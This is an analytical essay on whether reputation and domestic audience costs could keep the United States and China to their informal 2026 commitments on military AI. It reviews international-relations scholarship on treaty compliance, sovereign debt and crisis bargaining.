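# Reputation and Domestic Audience Costs as Supports for Compliance with International AI Agreements

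## What reputation and domestic politics are asked to do for AI agreements

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises between governments about how they will build or use the technology. No court or police force can make a power the size of the United States or China keep such a promise, so scholars of international relations have asked whether softer pressures could help. One is reputation, since other governments trust a state less after learning that it broke its word. Another is the domestic audience cost, which is the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public statement.

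A recent case illustrates what these pressures would have to sustain. On 19 November 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had handled preparatory talks with Beijing that autumn, told CNBC that the two men had agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, includes three versions of the commitment. Bessent first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that a human has to be involved before either country launches a "major military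 operation".

Those promises differ in scope. The first covers every military decision in which AI has a part, including the choice of a single target. The last covers only the start of a large operation, and would let software pick all the targets once a person had given the order to begin. Which of them Xi accepted would matter legally.

Neither government appears to have published a text that would settle it. The White House's release from Shenzhen, *ICYMI* (2026), recaps a Fox News interview with Trump. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and then said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained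 how the military agreement would work.

Beijing described the meeting differently. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi called on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions. It also presents the statement as Xi's own appeal, whereas Bessent had reported a joint conclusion. The only agreement it describes between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) pointed out that the Chinese embassy in Washington published a similar account with no specific new AI rules.

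In these accounts, the Chinese government has not told anyone, including its own citizens, that it made the promise Bessent described. The agreement may still be real, since leaders sometimes agree privately to things that one of them would rather not publish, and the phrase "under human control" is broad enough to cover the armed forces.

### The earlier promises

Shenzhen was the latest in a short series of meetings. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military uses of AI, and that meeting went badly from the start because the delegations were mismatched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

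The first real commitment came that November, when President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no treaty behind it and no means of verification. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes it as a signed agreement that only a human could launch a nuclear strike, but "signed" is too strong. The statement is still the best made commitment in the series, because it names one decision and each government included it in its own summary of the meeting.

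The next agreement came out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. American coverage, such as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), reported that the leaders discussed regulating AI and agreed to open government talks. The Chinese account was less specific. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, describing "constructive exchanges" on 19 May and an agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments. He mentioned better governance of AI in general terms but did not mention guardrails. By July another spokesperson was calling the result an "important consensus" that China was willing to implement, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). As China worded it, that consensus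 was a promise to talk. The two sides did so in September, in a session that China's commerce ministry described as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September 2026, produced something a little more concrete. The two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November. They announced this in separate statements that used different names for the talks. According to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), the White House wrote in its fact sheet that both sides had agreed to call them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference is trivial in itself, but it is a reason not to expect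 much precision from the two governments on harder points.

The Chinese side also announced an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries at a later date. Some observers still saw value in the September steps. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

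It is unclear what the incident channel obliges anyone to do. Bessent said in a November speech that either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Two days before Shenzhen, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, and the threshold for sending one was also unclear, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government that did not report an accident could therefore claim that it was not serious enough to report.

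Trump's own remarks on AI rules conflict. On the eve of the September summit, he said that AI would be a big topic and that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). A week after the summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026) while promoting a voluntary accord with the heads of six American technology companies. According to News Made Clear, he told the leaders assembled in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, but also told Fox News that he and Xi would work on reasonable rules.

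Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. Reuters, in the report AsiaOne carried, expected them to settle tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce there, and mentioned no AI item. The leaders could still put the military agreement in writing at that meeting, but there is no public sign that they plan to.

### Why no outsider can enforce them

Within a country, a judge can rule on a broken contract and the police can enforce the ruling. No comparable authority exists over states. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only when both governments have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its jurisdiction in general. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or force, but both countries hold a veto. When the Court ruled against the United States in 1986 over its actions in Nicaragua, the United States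 vetoed the resolution calling on it to comply. In the Shenzhen case, a judge would also have little evidence of what was agreed, since the only public record of the agreement is a minister's remarks on television.

That leaves the injured party to act for itself. If Beijing broke a promise on AI, Washington could drop its own side of the bargain or cut off more chips. Retaliation differs from a loss of reputation because it comes from the victim and responds to a single breach. It can be a strong deterrent, but the victim needs to have sanctions in reserve, and the two countries already use much of their leverage for other purposes. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, although there was no breach of an AI agreement to punish.

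Bessent said that the promise on military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". Others doubt that the two can be separated so easily. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also professed the value of AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Werbach similarly argues that neither country is likely to give up AI that finds unknown software flaws or helps to recruit spies, because it is useful to the country that has it, even though it is dangerous in hostile hands. Any restraint on cheating would therefore have to overcome each country's incentive to keep using such AI.

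### Breach, withdrawal and the two kinds of cost

A commitment here means a government's stated promise to do or not do something, whether in a treaty, a joint statement or a conversation. The Shenzhen agreement counts if Bessent reported it correctly.

A *breach* is conduct that breaks a commitment while the state is still bound by it. If a Chinese company's model caused a serious accident abroad that plainly fell under the incident channel, and Beijing hid it, that would be a breach. *Withdrawal* means leaving an agreement openly, with or without a clause that permits it. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the six months' notice that the treaty required.

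Withdrawing from an agreement and secretly breaching it do different damage. A state that withdraws gives its partners warning, so they can start to protect themselves, while a state that breaches in secret gains for as long as the breach stays hidden. Other governments may also judge the two differently, since a state that uses an exit clause has in one sense kept to the deal.

Informal promises make it harder to tell breach from withdrawal. The Shenzhen agreement has no published exit clause, notice period or expiry date, so a president could leave it with one sentence in an interview. It is also unclear how far a statement like Biden's in 2024 binds a successor. Trump's remarks in October 2026, however, were neither breach nor withdrawal, because he rejected wider cooperation that he had never promised. He had promised a channel and more talks in September, and Bessent was still describing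 both as under way in November.

Someone also has to notice a breach before it can hurt a government's reputation or its support at home. A missile silo is visible in satellite photographs, but only a handful of people in a command post know whether an officer decided to approve a strike or just clicked through a screen that software had filled in.

A state's *reputation for keeping agreements* is what others infer from its past conduct about whether it will honour its promises. Suppose the hidden accident in the earlier example becomes public a year later. Beijing then proposes a limit on autonomous weapons, and Washington, Tokyo and Delhi all refuse to join without inspectors. Beijing's reputation cost is the loss of deals it could once have made on its word alone.

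Most research on reputation in security affairs concerns the *reputation for resolve*, which is what others infer from a state's past conduct about whether it will fight or stand firm. A government that threatens force over a blockade and then lets the blockade stand shows its rivals something about its resolve, but very little about whether it honours treaties. A state may even improve one kind of reputation by damaging the other. A president who abandoned an AI limit to outbuild China, for example, might look both tougher and less trustworthy. The findings on resolve therefore carry over to AI agreements only with some care.

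An *audience cost* is the political damage a leader suffers at home for not doing what he or she publicly said. For example, a president might promise on television that no machine will ever order an American strike, then lose voters, or a few senators whose support he needed, when a leaked report reveals that he allowed it. That loss is an audience cost even if no foreign government cares.

### Two audiences

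Foreign governments might punish a leader for breaking a promise, and so might the public or elite on whom the leader depends at home, but these groups receive different information. A diplomat in London can compare Bessent's interview with Xinhua's report and notice that they differ. A Chinese citizen who relies on Xinhua has read only that Xi wants AI under human control, and has no pledge about military decisions to hold him to. Americans did hear the pledge, but from the Treasury Secretary on a business channel. Trump's own phrase to NBC was "minimum guardrails", and he says he did not discuss the content of the promise, so it would be difficult to show that he had broken it.

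Reputational damage and audience costs also fall on different parties. A bad reputation is usually thought to attach to the state, so a leader who cheats late in a term may leave most of the damage to a successor. An audience cost falls on the leader personally, but only if people at home object to the cheating, and they may be pleased to see a promise to a rival broken.

Scholars disagree about how much reputation and domestic politics do to keep states compliant. Rational institutionalists hold that self-interested states keep their agreements because breaking one would lose them cooperation they will want later. Others think domestic politics matters more, and argue that leaders keep public promises because voters, or elites in countries without competitive elections, would punish them for breaking their word. Sceptics reply that neither restrains a great power once it believes its security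 is at stake, and the US and Chinese governments already talk about AI in those terms.

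## The argument that states keep agreements to protect their reputation

States keep most of their international promises although nobody can force them to. The legal scholar Louis Henkin thought that nearly all states observe nearly all of their obligations nearly all of the time. Compliance is often easy to explain because the state had no wish to do anything else. It is harder to explain why a government follows a rule it would rather break, which Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, called the "puzzle of compliance".

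Robert Keohane's book became a standard statement of rational institutionalism. He wrote about trade, money and oil when American dominance of the world economy was fading and it was unclear whether cooperation would survive the decline. He assumed, as his realist opponents did, that governments are selfish. An argument that relied on goodwill would not have persuaded the realists.

Keohane's solution relies on the concept of "myopic self-interest", meaning what a government would want on one issue if it ignored the effects on every other issue. Suppose that a country's makers of nuts and bolts want protection from imports. The government might gain from protecting them, even if this breaks the trade rules. But it also wants foreign markets to stay open to the country's semiconductors, and breaking the rules would put that at risk. A selfish government that looks further ahead may therefore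 decide not to protect the nuts and bolts makers.

A state that breaks a trade agreement risks retaliation from its partners. But retaliation also hurts the state that carries it out, so each partner would rather leave it to another. When Keohane wrote, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, had used its formal provisions for retaliation only once, and without much effect. A government might also worry that its own breach would encourage others. However, that harm is spread across every member of the agreement and the rule-breaker bears only a small part of it, so Keohane thought precedent "a weak reed to lean on". A bad reputation, by contrast, harms the state that earned it, because future partners will hesitate to deal with that state. This gives even a small and entirely selfish country a reason to keep its agreements.

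He found a parallel in societies without a government. The anthropologist Elizabeth Colson had described communities where people gossiped about how well their neighbours did their duties and used the gossip to predict what each would do next. Often the only public crime there was "being a bad character". Gossip can control behaviour in this way only in a small group whose members deal with each other constantly.

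### From a breach to a lost deal

Reputation can restrain a government only if observers notice a breach and then judge the state less reliable. Later partners must also act on that judgment by refusing deals or asking for more in return.

In the earlier case, China hides an AI accident, the accident comes to light, and China then proposes a limit on autonomous weapons. Suppose Japan gains 10 if China keeps the limit and loses 20 if China cheats. Before the accident came to light, Japan thought there was a 90% chance that China would keep its word, so the deal would have been worth 7 to Japan on average (0.9 × 10 minus 0.1 × 20). If the news lowers Japan's estimate to 60%, the deal is worth minus 2. Japan will then turn it down unless China adds something to make up the difference, such as inspections or a trade concession.

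Some breaches damage a state's reputation more than others. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman developed this argument for international law in *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law* (2002) and later in his book *How International Law Works* (2008). In his account, a government that signs a treaty offers its reputation as collateral. It stands to lose most when the rule was clear, the violation was serious and other states know about it. Guzman argued that the damage also depends on why the state broke the rule. A breach in an obvious emergency hurts its reputation less because other states learn little from it about how the state will behave in ordinary years.

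The Shenzhen promise on military AI does poorly by these standards. A breach could be serious, but the wording is unsettled and outsiders would rarely see a violation.

Keohane thought international institutions could help with both problems. Governments can judge conduct against a written standard and share what they have observed at regular meetings. He argued that such institutions are useful mainly because they supply information, even when they cannot punish anyone. The US-China incident channel might eventually supply some of this information if the two governments agree on what they must report.

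Some governments also find it harder than others to win trust, even if they have never broken an agreement. Keohane borrowed this point from the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. A buyer who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will offer a low price for either, so owners of sound cars may not sell. Similarly, foreigners will discount the promises of a government that hides how it makes decisions, because they cannot tell whether its leaders mean what they say. American officials complained about leaks in Washington, but Keohane thought this openness made American commitments easier to believe. On this reasoning, Beijing would have to offer more than Washington to win the same trust. Keohane accepted that openness can also look like incoherence, which may make partners doubt that a country's leaders can carry out what they agreed. Trump's remarks on AI rules this autumn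 could easily raise that doubt.

### When keeping a promise pays

These pieces combine into a simple condition. A state will keep a commitment if its gain from a breach is smaller than the chance of exposure multiplied by the value of the cooperation it would then lose:

gain from breach < chance of exposure × cooperation lost

Suppose a breach would bring a government a gain of 10, and exposure would lose it future cooperation worth 15. If the chance of exposure is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 × 15 = 9. That is less than 10, so the government does better by cheating. If inspections raise the chance to 0.8, the expected loss becomes 12 and the government does better by complying. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reaches two thirds.

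The punishment was the same in both cases. The inspectors could not fine anyone, and the other governments cared about honesty as much as before. Better detection alone was enough to deter the government, which is why verification matters so much to people who expect reputation to sustain compliance. But if the gain from cheating rises above 15, even certain exposure will not deter the government.

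The loss of 15 depends on the government wanting further deals. Keohane wrote that a good reputation is valuable as long as governments expect to face a continuing series of issues with each other, and a state that expects to need few agreements has little to protect. The gain from cheating also usually comes before the loss. A president with a year left in office might value cooperation in the next decade at half its worth. The loss then counts for only 7.5, and he would cheat for a gain of 10 even if he were sure that everyone would find out.

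No government does this calculation with real figures, and Keohane said that no serious study of decision-making had found governments behaving as pure calculators. The condition is still useful because it shows what would have to be true for reputation to work. Keohane also noted, crediting the law professor Philip Heymann, that the incentive exists only where a state's actions are not secret and others can still retaliate effectively.

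### The evidence from government debt

Lending to foreign governments is a good place to study whether states suffer from a damaged reputation. A lender cannot seize a country that refuses to pay, yet people have lent to foreign governments for centuries and have usually been repaid. Interest rates also show roughly how much lenders trust each government, while arms control has no comparable measure of trust.

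Tomz made the fullest study of this question in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), which covers three centuries of international debt. In his theory, investors try to work out what kind of borrower they are dealing with. "Stalwarts" pay in good times and bad, "fair-weather" borrowers pay only in good times, and "lemons" may default even then. The theory makes testable predictions about investors' behaviour. A government borrowing for the first time should pay a higher interest rate, because it might be a lemon, and the rate should fall as it builds up a record of payment. A default in a general slump should damage a government's reputation less than one in a boom, because fair-weather borrowers and lemons both default in slumps. And a government that keeps paying when everyone expects it to default should rise in investors' opinion.

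Tomz concluded that lenders did behave in this way. He also tested the leading alternatives, including the idea that governments paid because they feared gunboats or trade sanctions, and argued that reputation explained the record better. This is the strongest support the argument has, because Tomz showed both that governments usually pay, which is easy to establish, and that lenders changed their estimate of a government in response to what it did, then charged it accordingly.

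The traditional view is that countries repay their debts so that they can borrow again, which makes sense only if they will need to borrow. In a well-known theoretical objection, the economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff pointed out in 1989 that a country could keep the money it owes, invest it abroad and draw on it in bad years, and so would not need its lenders' good opinion. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, accepted that a reputation for repayment cannot support lending on its own if a defaulter can still save this way. They argued that reputation may support lending when a country is involved in many relationships of trust at once, so that a default damages its dealings elsewhere.

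Like Keohane's example of the bolts and the semiconductors, Kehoe and Cole's answer works only if observers who distrust a state in one field also distrust it in others, which some scholars doubt. The objection they answer also applies more widely, because the condition above depends on cooperation that a state cannot replace. If a country could get the benefits of an AI agreement by spending more on its own defences, losing future agreements would hurt it less.

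The Confederacy's borrowing during the Civil War is weak evidence against Tomz. *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment* (Weidenmier 2004) recounts that the Confederacy sold bonds in England. Lenders had good reason to stay away, because several Confederate states had defaulted on their foreign debts in the 1840s and the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, had openly favoured repudiating such debts while he was in Congress. But the bonds paid for less than two percent of the Confederacy's spending. Holders could also exchange them for cotton at a favourable price, so they were relying on the value of cotton as well as on Davis's honesty.

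Debt suits the theory unusually well. A loan contract states the sum and the date, so there is little room to dispute whether the borrower has paid, and bondholders know at once if the money does not arrive. In the terms of the worked example, the chance of exposure is close to 1, far higher than it will be for most promises about software.

### Do treaties change behaviour, or only sort states?

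*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) is the best-known test of reputation and treaty law. It examines one rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Article VIII of the Fund's founding treaty forbids governments from restricting payments for current international transactions. For example, if an importer owes money to a foreign supplier, the government must let the importer obtain the foreign currency to pay. Governments short of foreign currency are often tempted to refuse.

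The rule makes a good test because members choose when to accept it. A country that joins the IMF may keep its existing restrictions under a transitional arrangement with no time limit. Once it accepts Article VIII, the obligation is legally binding and permanent. The IMF has some formal power to punish violators, including by cutting off access to its money, but it has used that power very rarely. Beth Simmons used the IMF's published data on national restrictions to study which governments accepted the obligation, which of them then complied, and whether acceptance itself affected their behavior.

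She found that it did. The effect was especially strong in the first few years after a government had lifted restrictions, which she interpreted as an effort to rebuild a damaged reputation. Governments with a strong reputation for the rule of law at home were also more likely to comply, presumably because they had more to lose. Simmons attributed the pressure to investors and traders, who can take their business elsewhere if they think a government's word is unreliable. In her view, accepting Article VIII made a reversal more damaging because it gave investors and traders a clear standard to judge by and regular IMF consultations that would reveal a violation.

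Simmons also found that governments tended to accept the rule and keep it if other countries in their region did so. She gave two reasons why a breach should do less damage to a government's reputation when others are also in breach. Investors may take widespread violation as a sign of hard times, which reveals little about any one government, and they cannot easily punish everybody. The regional pattern could also arise because neighbours suffer the same recessions and copy each other's policies. But if Simmons is right, reputation supports an agreement only while most parties are keeping it. This would be a weakness in an agreement between two powers, because a single suspected violator would be half of the parties.

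In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) argued that much of what Simmons found is a selection effect, in which the countries that sign a treaty are those that would have complied anyway. Similarly, people who sign a pledge to stop smoking probably smoke less afterwards than people who do not, but they may have been going to stop anyway. The IMF encouraged countries to accept Article VIII when it believed they were ready, so the signatories were not a random group.

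A statistical analysis can control for measurable differences between signatories and other states, such as their trade balances. But nobody has a measure of a finance minister's determination to keep markets open, which could lead a country both to sign and to comply. Jana von Stein therefore built a statistical model to estimate the effect of the commitment separately from the measured and unmeasured factors that led countries to sign. She concluded that the unmeasured factors mattered a good deal and that the legal commitment had little effect of its own. In her terms, treaties "screen" states, showing which ones already intended to comply, but do little to "constrain" them.

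Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection is a real problem but pointed out that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. This seems right, and the two may even depend on each other. Insincere governments decline to accept Article VIII because they expect a breach to harm them. If a breach had no consequences, any government could accept the article, and others could learn nothing about its intentions from its acceptance.

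Simmons and Hopkins also argued that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed, and that it was statistically inconsistent, so it would not settle on the true answer even with unlimited data. They showed that selection explained little of the gap between her estimates and the original ones. When they compared signatories with closely similar non-signatories, they again found that the commitment had an effect. But that comparison can match countries only on measured traits, so it does not fully answer von Stein's concern about unmeasured ones. A fair reading is that Article VIII probably changed some governments' behaviour, but by less than a simple comparison of signatories and non-signatories would suggest.

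### Easy promises and hard ones

If the United States and China both kept their Lima promise to keep nuclear launches under human control for twenty years, this would be little evidence that reputation made them comply. Neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, so both would be doing what they already meant to do.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that compliance with treaties in general is often high because states write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues therefore focused on the "depth" of an agreement, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise do. They were answering scholars who had noticed that compliance was high and enforcement rare, and had concluded that enforcement was mostly unnecessary. Those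 scholars thought violations usually come from unclear rules or weak administration, so the remedy is to clarify the rules and help countries carry them out. Downs and colleagues accepted the facts but rejected the conclusion.

If the treaty in the worked example asked for almost nothing, the gain from breaking it might be 1 instead of 10, and an expected loss of 9 would be far more than enough to deter a government from cheating. A deeper treaty asks for more, so the gain from cheating rises and the same loss is no longer enough. Compliance with shallow treaties, however many there are, therefore does not show whether reputation could sustain a deep one. Downs and his co-authors expected deep agreements to need real enforcement.

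Keohane's book, written twelve years earlier, contains a partial answer. By the early 1980s the United States wanted to shield several industries from foreign competition. Import quotas would have been simpler and would have let the American side keep more of the profit from higher prices, but they broke GATT rules. The United States instead persuaded exporting countries to limit their own sales through "voluntary export restraints". These took laborious negotiations and often left loopholes that let imports keep growing. The American government accepted these drawbacks to avoid openly breaking the rules, so the rules probably mattered to it.

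That kind of respect for a rule may achieve little, since in the same episode the protection went ahead under another name. An AI agreement would have similar loopholes. If the Shenzhen promise applies only to a "major military operation", a government could preserve its record of compliance by describing its operations as minor.

Keohane also cited the international monetary system that governments set up at Bretton Woods in 1944. The United States followed its rules for some years although they restricted American policy, then broke them unilaterally in August 1971. The case therefore supports both sides, because the rules constrained the United States for a time but gave way when keeping them became too burdensome.

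A different reply is that counting violations can make international law look less effective than it is. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, an essay based on remarks at a 2014 conference of international lawyers, warns against judging the law by compliance alone. If a treaty requires each country to cut a pollutant by 40%, a country that cuts 25% is in breach. But if that country would otherwise have cut nothing, the treaty has changed its conduct far more than an easy treaty with perfect compliance would have. This is a good reason to compare a state's behaviour with what it would have done without the treaty. It does not directly support the argument about reputation, which still needs evidence that fear of a bad name produced the 25% cut.

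### How far evidence from markets carries

Almost all of this evidence comes from economics, and markets have features that make reputation work well. A government that wants to borrow faces many competing lenders, who care only whether it will repay and lose only money if they misjudge it. They can respond to a default by adding a percentage point to the interest rate, so even a slightly worse reputation costs the government money. In security affairs, a great power may have a single important partner, which is also its main rival and usually has to either sign an agreement or walk away.

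The theory's proponents knew that it might not apply well to security. Keohane confined his book to the world economy, and noted that even Adam Smith, an advocate of free trade, put defence ahead of wealth. Guzman wrote in 2002 that reputation was least likely to decide what states do about war, arms control and alliances. Research on alliances offers some evidence that reputation matters in security, but it concerns promises made to friends rather than rivals.

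*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, an article in the *Washington University Global Studies Law Review*, tries to extend the argument to security. It observes that scholars usually count only one loss to a violator's reputation, exclusion from future treaties. If that were the only loss, law might well be powerless where security is at stake. The article proposes that a breach can also give other states a common signal to treat the violator as a threat. They might then arm against it or draw closer together, which would hurt even a country that wanted no more treaties.

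For AI agreements, this effect would probably vary between countries. The United States and China already regard each other as threats, so neither would learn much if the other broke a promise. A broken promise could matter more to India, Japan or the Gulf states, which have to decide whose chips and models to rely on. They would worry about relying on a country that had lied about its AI systems, and they could turn to its competitors.

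## The argument that leaders keep promises for fear of their own public

An audience cost seems to hold a government to its word more directly than a bad reputation abroad does, because it falls on the leader who broke the promise and can come within days. But James Fearon, the political scientist who made the idea famous, was trying to explain threats of war. The theory needs several changes before it applies to promises, and most of them weaken it.

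### How a public crisis locks a leader in

Threats are hard to believe because they are easy to make. A leader who will never fight for an island has an incentive to say that he will. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) looked for something that would make sincere and insincere leaders behave differently. In his model, two states dispute a prize in public, and at every moment each can escalate, attack or back down. An attack by either means war. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the leader who backed down incurs an audience cost at home, which grows as the confrontation goes on. A leader who has spent two months telling the nation that the island is vital will look worse giving it up than one who drops the matter after a day.

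Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the model with an audience cost that grows at a steady rate, which makes it easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose war would cost each leader 12, and each week of crisis raises the cost of backing down by 3 for country A's leader but only 1 for country B's. After four weeks, backing down would cost A's leader as much as war, so he will no longer yield. B's leader does not reach that point until week twelve. If the crisis lasts four weeks, B's leader will therefore retreat at a cost of 4 rather than fight at a cost of 12. If he can foresee this, he does better to give way on the first day, when backing down costs nothing. A wins the prize even though it is no stronger than B and does not want the prize more.

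In Fearon's full model, each leader knows his own costs of war but can only guess his opponent's, so both may hold out for a while. As the audience costs of retreat grow, the leaders who remain in the crisis are increasingly likely to be the ones who would fight. Holding out therefore gives each side evidence of the other's resolve that words alone could not provide. Fearon also concluded that the visible balance of military power has no direct effect on who yields once a crisis has begun, because both sides took it into account beforehand. Instead, the side with greater audience costs is less likely to yield. He expected this to favor democracies, though later scholars have argued that many autocrats face such costs too.

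It follows, oddly, that a leader should want a public that will punish him. Özyurt found an exception by assuming that some leaders are stubborn and will never back down, and that the others can imitate them. In his model, a flexible leader with low audience costs gives way more often, so if he is still holding out after some weeks, his opponent has more reason to think he is stubborn. This can outweigh the advantage of having tougher voters when the prize is small compared with the cost of war, or when both sides already seem likely to be stubborn.

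Leaders seem to choose when to expose themselves to audience costs. Özyurt points out that President George H. W. Bush threatened Iraq explicitly after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, while he and Bill Clinton both stayed vague about Bosnia. Some historians go further and doubt that audience costs decided any of the great crises. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that presidents can set the size of these costs by the language they use. If the same is true of promises, a president who speaks only of "minimum guardrails" on AI has kept his audience costs very low.

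### Tied hands and sunk costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a leader to show that he is serious. He can tie his hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he fails to follow through, such as making a vow on television. Or he can sink costs by spending money at once, for example on mobilising troops, that he cannot recover whether or not he fights.

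Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands with a vow than by mobilising, because a vow does them no harm if the opponent gives way, while mobilisation has to be paid for in any case. But tying their hands also raises the risk of war, because a leader who then meets resistance has made retreat too damaging to himself. Fearon admitted that the result on bluffing is puzzling, because its reasoning does not seem to hold in every real case.

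Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied the distinction between tied hands and sunk costs to international bodies, which might influence states either by creating commitments or by serving as costly signals. Scrapping a finished autonomous weapon just before talks on limiting such weapons is good evidence that a government is sincere at the time, but it gives the government little reason to keep its promise five years later, when the money is gone and a better weapon is available. A public vow does give it a reason, provided that voters still remember and care. In the terms of the dispute over the IMF's rule on currency restrictions, sunk costs can screen governments, but only tied hands can constrain them. Some measures do both. A government that lets inspectors into its data centres spends money and gives up secrecy, and it also makes a later breach easier to discover.

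### From threats to promises

When a president threatens to expel an invader and then does nothing, the public can see that the invader is still there, but a broken promise may leave no visible trace. Bearce and Cook (2015) observe that the audience cost argument assumes citizens notice when their government violates an international agreement. That is a demanding assumption when the agreement covers software inside a command post.

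Audience costs probably also change differently over time in a crisis than after a promise of restraint. A crisis holds the public's attention, and each new speech makes backing down more damaging for the leader. A promise of restraint has to be kept for years, while the public thinks about other matters. In Fearon's model the costs rise week by week, but after a summit they could easily shrink unless the leader keeps repeating the promise or the opposition keeps reminding people of it.

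The most important difference is that a leader who breaks a promise has usually gained something by it, and voters may share in the gain, while a leader who abandons a threat has usually lost what he was demanding. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, asked whether a leader's audience cares more about consistency between words and deeds or about the policy itself. A voter who thinks that limits on military AI are foolish may dislike that the president broke his word and still be glad that the limits are gone.

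The condition for keeping a promise therefore has one more term than the condition for reputation:

gain from breach < chance the public learns × (support lost for breaking the promise − support won from people who like the result)

Suppose a president has promised on television that a human will approve every strike, but could now secretly let software approve strikes instead. The military advantage is worth as much to him as 3 points of approval. If the public finds out, he will lose 10 points for breaking his word and gain 4 from people who think the country is safer, for a net loss of 6. He keeps the promise if the chance of discovery is 60%, because the expected loss of 3.6 points outweighs the military advantage, but breaks it if the chance is 40%, because the expected loss is then only 2.4.

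Now suppose the public likes the result of the breach as much as it dislikes the broken promise, so the leader would lose 10 points and gain 10. He would then have nothing to fear at home, even if discovery were certain. Inspections could still expose him to foreign governments, but they would not make him fear his own public. If voters liked the result even more, he would have a reason to announce the breach himself.

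Experiments give some reason to take this possibility seriously. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a replication of an earlier survey, found no loss of support for a leader who entered a conflict after promising to stay out.

The chance that the public learns of a broken promise also depends on who tells it. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, traced audience costs to voters' ability to punish policies that they would reject if they knew as much as the government does. Voters can learn from the opposition, which has reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet, or from the media, which may be biased or mistaken. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that the theory implicitly requires a free press, because without one the public has no reliable account of how a leader's foreign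 policy turned out. Even a free press would struggle to check the television promise in the example, because a reporter would need a source who had watched the software at work and was willing to disclose classified information.

### Why voters would punish a broken word

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz pointed out in 1999 that bluffing is sometimes the right move, as anyone who has played poker knows. If a president bluffs sensibly and the other side calls the bluff, his voters might see no reason to mind.

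Fearon argued that the public punishes a leader who backs down because he has violated the nation's honour. Others said that he has damaged the country's credibility, so its next threat will be less effective. Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith developed this idea in 2002, arguing that credibility can belong to the leader personally, in which case voters can restore it by replacing a leader whom foreigners no longer believe. If that were right, audience costs and reputation would be closely connected, because the public would punish a leader to protect the country's standing abroad.

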